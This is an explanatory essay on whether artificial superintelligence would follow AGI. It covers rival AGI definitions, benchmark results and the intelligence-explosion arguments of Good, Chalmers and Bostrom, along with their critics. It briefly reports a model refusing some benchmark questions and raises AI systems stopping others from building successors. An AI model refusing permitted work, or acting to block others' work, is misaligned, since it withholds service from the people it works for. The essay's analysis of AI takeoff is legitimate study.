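# Artificial superintelligence after AGI: the intelligence-explosion argument and the uncertainty about its timing

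## What are narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Many researchers expect AI to reach it in three stages. The first is narrow AI, which is built for one task or a limited range of tasks. The second is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The third is superintelligence, which nobody has built. Definitions of AGI differ a lot, so whether anybody has built one depends on the definition used.

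The standard example of narrow AI is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It played Go better than nearly anyone alive but could do nothing else. AGI has no example that everyone accepts. It is easiest to picture as a remote colleague who can do any job that people do at a computer about as well as a competent professional, learning the unfamiliar parts along the way. A superintelligence would do those same jobs better than the best specialist in each, from mathematics to law.

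### What would count as superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in 1965. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Most people now use the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest".

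Bostrom described three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. This is physically possible because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Bostrom imagined a copy of a human brain running ten thousand times faster, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds, organised so well that the whole outperforms any existing mind or institution across many general fields. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of it. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees. Bostrom argued that the distinction matters less in the long run, since a superintelligence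 of any form could develop the technology to build the others.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter definition of superintelligence than Good's: a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A machine that outthinks every individual would meet Good's definition but could still be less capable than a pharmaceutical company, or than all the world's number theorists working together.

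A developer might clear this higher bar by running many AI systems together, even if none was brilliant on its own. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing power and efficiency kept growing at recent rates for another decade, developers could in principle run about ten billion AI instances, more than the human population, for every one they can run today. If each instance were about as good as a competent professional and the instances could coordinate, they could form a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Ten billion people would not automatically do good research together, and nobody knows how much better ten billion AI systems would do.

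### Rival definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could work almost anywhere that human intelligence is needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Most definitions since then require AGI to match people at cognitive tasks, but they differ on which tasks and which people.

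Economic definitions of AGI are based on the labour market. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which refers to something measurable. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, and found two faults in this one. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only when somebody deploys it, so a law against AI doctors would make the same software less of an AGI. Money alone is also a crude measure. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone brings in billions without being generally intelligent.

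Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold for AGI with a scale. They rated systems on performance (how well they do tasks) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do), based on what a system can do in tests, whether or not it has been deployed. The table gives their levels with examples from the original 2023 classification.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
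|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that moved virtual blocks on typed commands | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
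| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, a chess program | None (this would be ASI) |

A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so one outstanding ability does not raise its rating. In September 2023, chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but their weaker arithmetic and factual accuracy kept their overall rating at Emerging. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which builds on the scale, also reports only "Emerging AGI" for systems from about 2024.

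*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* illustrates the contrast using AlphaGo, a system that performs near the top level but only in a single domain.

Morris and colleagues compare systems with "skilled adults", which is a demanding standard. They measure a system's English prose against people who are fluent in English, and presumably its programming against programmers. A model could write better code than 95% of the population and still be worse than the median programmer. Burnell and colleagues chose a wider group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The same system can therefore be rated differently depending on which group it is compared with.

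Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors tried to create a test for AGI, which they define as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed by finding which test results tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI. They applied the test to OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

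| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, and critics have questioned how it is calculated and what it shows. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together instead of adding them, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total from 57% to zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between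 sessions should be called AGI, however fast it is. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the score.

Burnell and colleagues go further and do not use a single score. They list their own ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition, and propose to compare a system with the distribution of human performance on each. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the human sample on every faculty. They also warn that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines and that machines may have abilities people lack, which is a problem for any test that takes its categories from human psychology.

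Researchers disagree more sharply about tools. Developers make up for a model's missing memory by giving it a very long text to work from, or a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Testing the whole system seems better for predicting what AI will do to the world, because people use the whole system. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect the workarounds to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

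People disagreed about whether GPT-4 was an AGI because they defined the term differently, but nobody disputed what it could do. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of that year, including GPT-4, were already AGIs. They considered generality the key property, and these models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality without reliable performance is not enough, and put the same generation of chatbots at the lowest level of their scale. They also judged that OpenAI's own definition of AGI corresponds to level 4, three levels higher. GPT-4 scored 27% on the 2025 test, where 100% would be AGI.

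Better models have not settled the disagreement. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, rates current systems as superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert-level at coding tasks that take several hours, but notes that even the 2025 update of the levels paper does not label them "Competent". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and finds that the systems of 2024 and 2025 do not qualify as AGI under the test-based ones, because those require a system to match humans across the full range of abilities. The choice of definition also changes forecast dates, sometimes by many years.

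### How a modern AI system is made and run

Knowing where a model's abilities come from helps explain the uneven scores. A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights and feed the network an enormous quantity of text, code and images. At each step the network predicts the next fragment of text. The training program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After trillions of fragments, the network has learned a good deal about language and the world it describes.

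Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum or code that must pass tests. When an attempt succeeds, the training makes similar attempts more likely. The model's abilities develop through training rather than being programmed by hand, and they grow where there is plenty of data or a quick way to check success. Mathematics and programming have both.

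After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model produces an answer one fragment at a time by running the arithmetic again. It can use the information in a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the weights, which is why the score for memory storage is zero. Many current models write long private reasoning before they answer. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in software that lets it run programs, search, and call on other models. Because the weights are a file, a company can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow.

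All of this takes computing power, or compute, which can be divided into three uses. Training compute goes into making a model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, mostly by training smaller models to see whether a change helps. Inference compute goes into running finished models, for customers or inside the company. These uses compete, because a chip serving customers is not available for an experiment.

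Developers can also get more from the chips they have. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute they need to reach a given level of capability. If it triples every year, a model that costs 900 units of compute today costs 300 next year and 100 the year after. Threefold a year is about what researchers have found for matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network that was a landmark in 2012, and Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold a year for recent models. They combine efficiency with two other trends: each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing every year, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times. Multiplying these gives the growth of "effective compute":

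1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. With the sixfold estimate, the product would be 22.5, and the results of the two assumptions would differ by a factor of 32 after five years. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability grows in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed step each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor. In the second case, progress would be slow despite the rapid growth in effective compute.

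AI research is the work of improving all these numbers, and most of it is routine. A researcher has an idea for changing the network, the data or the training procedure, writes the code, and compares small training runs with and without the change. If the change still helps at a larger scale, it goes into the next big model. Other people clean data, repair training runs that crash, build tests, or make finished models cheaper to run. Occasionally somebody finds something like the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all large language models, but Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes that add up. This is relevant to whether AI could do the work, because small changes with measurable results look easier to automate than rare insights.

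### Has AI followed the stages?

AI systems have become more general. For decades researchers built a separate system for each job, and now one model writes code, proves theorems and reads charts. But AI's abilities have not risen evenly towards the human level and then evenly past it.

Mathematics is the most extreme case. In November 2026 a proof, made with AI, appeared of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite a version of the generalized hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Genewein and colleagues list further results by AI systems, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid (the forced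 Navier–Stokes problem) and a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. "Human-level" is the wrong description for this kind of work, because generations of very good mathematicians had left such problems open.

Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The leading model still falls short of the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work. It does not yet equal professionals on half of these projects, all of which are jobs a client can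 send over the internet. But the top score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, and at that pace the gap may not last long.

*Humanity's First Exam* was designed to find failures on questions that look trivial. One shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if some model on their test panel had got it wrong at least once and at least three out of four people had solved the original version. The final set has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related ones, and they put each question to 18 models six times.

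The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers. On this measure, the five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop would occur even if errors fell at random, since a model that was right 97% of the time would then get sixteen answers right in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is well above that because a model fails certain questions repeatedly and rarely misses most of the others. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model never got right and the other half to questions that it sometimes got right.

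The 86% does not show that models are below human level, because it required sixteen correct answers in a row, while the human volunteers answered each original question only once. The volunteers, who had no tools, got 90.8% right, which is worse than the best models on a single try. The questions were also selected from known trouble spots, so the scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

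People and models fail on different things. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects, which was among the easiest tasks for people. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by a single object or step. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual judgment, found a similar pattern. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% were errors of perception and only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning.

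Even the ranking of models depends on what you measure. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as much as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects. But on *Humanity's First Exam*, it got 73.7% on the strict measure and came ninth, while GPT-6 Astra got 83.4% and came fourth. Fable lost some points by refusing to answer a few questions, but answering them would not have closed the gap. I doubt that the question of which model is closer to AGI has an answer.

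The three-stage picture is right about the growth in breadth and the order of the stages, though the order is true by definition, because a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains must already match them in most. The definitions leave open the distance between AGI and superintelligence. Under a test like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system counts as AGI only when its weakest ability reaches the human level, and by then its strongest may have passed that level years earlier. A system could outdo every living mathematician long before it qualifies as AGI if it still could not count coffee mugs. If superintelligence followed soon after AGI, the transition would seem fast largely because the system was labelled AGI so late.

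The picture also leaves out skill at AI research, the ability on which Good's explosion depends. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, and they observe that some strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI. Much of AI research consists of code, mathematics and experiments with measurable results, where current models are strong, and very little of it requires interpreting photographs. It does require judgment over long projects, which may suffer from the models' lack of lasting memory. But a company could plausibly have an automated AI researcher that still fails the tests for AGI, and the feedback loop could be running while people still disagreed about whether to call the system AGI.

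## Why would superintelligence follow AGI?

The best-known reason to expect superintelligence after AGI is that AI that can design AI well would design better AI, which would be even better at designing AI. A simpler reason does not depend on this feedback loop. Human ability is probably not the highest possible, and once a company has software that works as well as a person, it can run many copies and run them fast. Critics have mostly attacked the feedback loop, and several of their objections do not refute the simpler argument.

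### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good had the idea of an intelligence explosion years before his famous paper. In a 1959 report that Stafforini quotes in *Irving John Good*, he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Good (1962) guessed that a machine with the intelligence of a baby might cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that spending a small percentage more would then produce "the baby Newton and better".

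The version that nearly everybody quotes comes from 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and is only three sentences long. In steps, it goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
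4. *(Unstated)* Each improvement makes the next one at least as achievable.
5. So machine intelligence would keep growing until it had left human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than any human, so it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so improvement seems to continue endlessly even without step 4.

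But endless improvement can add up to very little. Suppose the machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, which designs one that is 5% more capable, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21% more capable than the first. If every gain were 10%, capability would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but in his three sentences he gives no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones.

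In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the missing premise as a question about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much ability an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. The Chicago reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

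Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI, depending on its returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If returns are well below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the result is a "fizzle". If returns are about one, AI progress resembles the steady growth of the world economy. If they are well above one, the result is Good's intelligence explosion. To support the explosion case, he pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to require exponentially more effort. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about AI because natural selection and a research laboratory search for improvements in very different ways.

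Good wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. His guess that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks better today. In his most famous sentence, he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. People tend to leave out that condition, but Vernor Vinge included it when he quoted the sentence in *Technological Singularity*.

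### Chalmers's version

Academic philosophers mostly ignored the subject until Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anybody who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

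1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers set cautious timescales, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

He offers two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a physical system, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second argument is less secure, as he later acknowledged, because intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and people would still find themselves on a planet where it had.

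The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. He expected machine learning to be extendible. Developers use it to make today's models and have been extending it for years, and in mathematics the models are now well past the level of good mathematicians. So this premise has much better support now than it had in 2010.

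Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ depends on a premise missing from Good's argument. This premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that a system that is more intelligent by some proportion is always better at designing intelligent systems by the same proportion. His main evidence is that small differences between designers seem to produce large differences between designs. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers adds that the thesis needs to hold only for one kind of AI, over the number of generations it would take to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

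Good's argument depends on the premise that a better designer can create a correspondingly better designer. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) recounts a parallel argument from a teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley. A "superteacher" who was better than every existing teacher at every kind of teaching would also be better at training teachers, and so could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but the conclusion is implausible. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can improve. AI design may well be different because a designer, unlike a teacher, can change the "brain" of the system being improved, but that depends on facts about AI research that Good's argument does not establish.

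Chalmers lists what could prevent an explosion:

| Obstacle | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| Limits in intelligence space | Humans are already near the highest possible intelligence |
| Failure of takeoff | Higher intelligence is possible, but humans cannot build it |
| Diminishing returns | Each generation improves on the last by a smaller amount |
| Weak correlation | AI gets better at designing AI but not at much else |
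| Situational defeaters | A disaster or a shortage of resources stops the work |
| Motivational defeaters | People or AI systems choose not to build successors, or stop others from doing so |

He reserves the word "defeater" for the last two rows, where systems have the ability to build better systems but don't use it. His conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters, so a war or a ban that stopped AI research would not refute it. Of the reasons the ability itself might run out, he takes diminishing returns most seriously. But he thinks that if anything prevents superintelligence, it will most likely be somebody's choice. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not block such research, because a foreign power might then reach superintelligence first.

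Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose human-level AI designs computer chips and needs two years to double their speed. Running on the faster chips, the same AI does two years' worth of thinking in one year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. The laws of physics rule that out, but the AI could become very fast before reaching their limits, even without becoming more intelligent.

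### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the question as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to make the system one unit more intelligent. If a laboratory doubles its effort while each improvement becomes twice as hard, progress continues at the same rate.

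The formula helps show where a feedback loop would come in. At first, people supply all the effort. As the system improves, it contributes more, until it supplies most of the effort itself. From then on, every gain in intelligence also increases the effort. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort grows in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by the same percentage every year. If recalcitrance falls, growth speeds up, and if it rises faster than effort does, growth slows down. Which of these happens depends on how recalcitrance changes, which the formula does not specify.

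Bostrom thought that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might fall, and one of his illustrations used the history of computing. If systems double in capability every 18 months while people put in constant effort, each unit of improvement must be getting easier as the systems get better. Thorstad replied in the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the effort was far from constant. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. This removes the historical support for falling recalcitrance, at least in hardware.

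Bostrom also described untapped resources that a new human-level AI could use at once. It could read the whole Library of Congress, for example, or move to a much larger computer. Readers in an online discussion of his book, *Superintelligence 6*, doubted that these would still be available, because an AI that could read extremely fast would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. They turned out to be right. Developers trained language models on a large share of all public text, using huge numbers of chips, while the models were still well below human level at most things. Bostrom's remaining suggestion, that a single clever insight might be all that is missing, is possible, but as Thorstad observes, Bostrom gives no evidence that such an insight remains to be found.

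### An argument without self-improvement

Even if recalcitrance rises and the feedback loop dies out, superintelligence could still follow AGI because of two facts about machines that are unrelated to their ability to design better ones.

Human ability is not a natural ceiling. Chalmers argues that because evolution produced human intelligence only recently, it would be surprising if that intelligence were close to the maximum. Games provide direct evidence. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky noted that programs had recently become much better at Go very quickly, without anything he would call a self-improving AI. Developers trained them, and their improvement did not stop at the level of the human champion. The AI proofs of 2026 show the same thing in mathematics. People might still be close to the best possible at some other ability, such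 as political judgment, but nobody has given a good reason to think so.

Software also has advantages over equally skilled people. Training another surgeon takes well over a decade, but a company can duplicate a trained model by copying a file, and the copy has all of the original's skills immediately. Copies can also share what they learn. Today this takes time, because a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the copies have to exchange written notes or wait for the developer to train their experience into the next version. Every copy of that version then has the new skill, whereas each medical student has to learn anatomy from the beginning.

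Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how large a workforce this could produce. They start with OpenAI, which has enough computing power for running models to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The rest is division:

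10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

A day's work could easily take ten times more or fewer tokens than assumed, so the estimated AI workforce ranges from 2 million to 200 million. Even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies now employ. If developers merely kept making models more efficient to run at the present pace, the same chips could support a workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

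The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's models, and it might need more. It also assumes that the company would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. Neither problem seems decisive, since a tenth of the capacity would still run two million AI researchers on the central estimate.

It is harder to estimate how much these researchers would achieve, because the calculation gives only their number. Twenty million copies of one model might have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. They would also have to share the chips on which they test their ideas. In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

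Speed could make up for some of this. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did in five years. He thought it would be nearly as far above people as people are above mice, even if it used no idea beyond human reach. Such a being would need a speed-up of about 160 million times, far more than anybody has proposed. At the ten-thousandfold speed that Bostrom imagined for a copied brain, five years of thinking would take about four and a half hours. But the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and purify uranium, and physical steps such as the setting of concrete would have taken just as long.

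So copying and speed give a plausible route from AGI to collective or speed superintelligence that does not depend on the proportionality thesis. But this route assumes that the copies can divide up difficult work and that thinking limits progress more than factories or experiments do.

### Are the growth claims supported?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most thorough attack on the feedback loop. Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a sensible concept, but he disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above the human level. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of world population predicted an infinite population by 2026, but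 growth has since slowed.

Thorstad's central argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow growth further.

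Thorstad also thinks Chalmers gives very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's one example, Turing, comes from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. One good early result can't show that returns will hold up over many generations. The example also fails to separate intelligence from skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design computers.

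These criticisms of Chalmers seem right, but they show only that the growth claims lack support, not that they are false. Thorstad moved toward this weaker conclusion, calling the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version.

Defenders of the feedback loop can also accept the fishing argument. If each idea takes more work than the last, progress slows when the number of researchers is fixed. In the loop it isn't fixed, because each improvement lets the same chips run more or better researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the ideas get harder. Thorstad's examples from medicine and farming don't settle this, because a new drug does not produce more chemists. Chan and colleagues find that the available estimates for AI research suggest acceleration, though the data are limited and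 the uncertainty is large.

Thorstad is arguing against the prospect of machines that exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He concedes that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. But a system much better than the best specialists in virtually every field would already count as superintelligent on the usual definition, and it might be only a few such steps beyond AGI.

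Another of his arguments is less convincing now than when he made it. Thorstad wrote that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. He challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that had grown exponentially, and said that nobody had done so. Elo ratings, the usual measure in both games, are a poor example because they are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. And in March 2025 the evaluation organisation METR published a measure of the kind he had asked for, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, in skilled-human working time. It was doubling about every seven months, and Chan and colleagues report that the doubling has become faster since 2024. People can reasonably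 doubt that task length measures intelligence, so this doesn't prove that intelligence is growing exponentially. Developers were also using more computing power and more staff throughout, so the trend is weak evidence of what a feedback loop would do alone.

### Does intelligence depend on its environment?

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued against the idea of runaway self-improvement in an essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that intelligence is "situational" and that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, with most human intelligence stored in civilisation. The environment, rather than the brain, currently limits what people can do. If he is right,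 its surroundings would soon limit a better artificial brain too, and redesigning it again would not help.

Chollet complained that believers in the intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the world. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the perspective of 1517. The second example fits Chollet's view better, because people's brains hardly changed in those five hundred years and the "magic" came from what they had written down, built and taught each other.

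Chalmers gave a more direct answer, to other critics, five years before Chollet's essay. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, developers can put the AI in a robot or surround it with other intelligent systems. Much of this has already happened. Language models learn from an enormous written record of human culture, and developers now connect them to the internet, software tools and other models. Millions of copies working together would also add to that record.

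Part of Chollet's essay seems to rely on the idea that no problem-solving method works better than any other across all possible problems. A commenter in a forum discussion of *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because it covers universes where everything happens at random, while a superintelligence would only have to outperform people in ours.

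Chollet's remaining claim is that an AI's surroundings limit its progress, but how much they do so depends on the kind of work. An AI working on a cure for a disease has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, but one working on better AI can often change some code, run an experiment in the same data centre and see the result. His objection is therefore weaker for AI research, which the feedback loop depends on, than for most other sciences.

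### Is intelligence one quantity?

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all write as if intelligence were something a machine could have more or less of, like memory. Many critics reject this. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that he neglects the question of what intelligence is. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots per second as another is twice as smart, or only slightly smarter because the extra power lets it forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

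Whether there is an intelligence explosion can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the same scale. He thinks the scale must match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence closely enough for "far greater than human" to describe something real.

He also offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on whether anything counts as "general intelligence". It needs an ability, G, that helps a system create other systems with more of G. Programming might be one. Suppose that people can create a system with 1.1 times their own level of G, and that any increase in a system's G raises the G of the best system it can create at least proportionally. Then the new system can create one with at least 1.1 times its own level, and so on, so G grows by at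 least 10% per generation. The argument also needs some other ability that people care about, H, such as scientific reasoning, which increases when G increases enough. If both conditions hold, H grows as well.

This answers the objection, but it makes the conclusion depend on how closely different abilities are related. Judging by today's models, they may be only loosely related, since the same model may prove a famous conjecture and miscount coffee mugs. An explosion in AI research skill might therefore produce a system that is brilliant at AI research but ordinary in other fields, which would not be a superintelligence. Chalmers replies that research skill and other abilities need not improve together in the same system. A brilliant AI researcher that is bad at medicine might still be able to build another AI that is good at it. This is plausible in fields with training data and quick tests,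 such as mathematics, but less so in fields where success takes years to judge.

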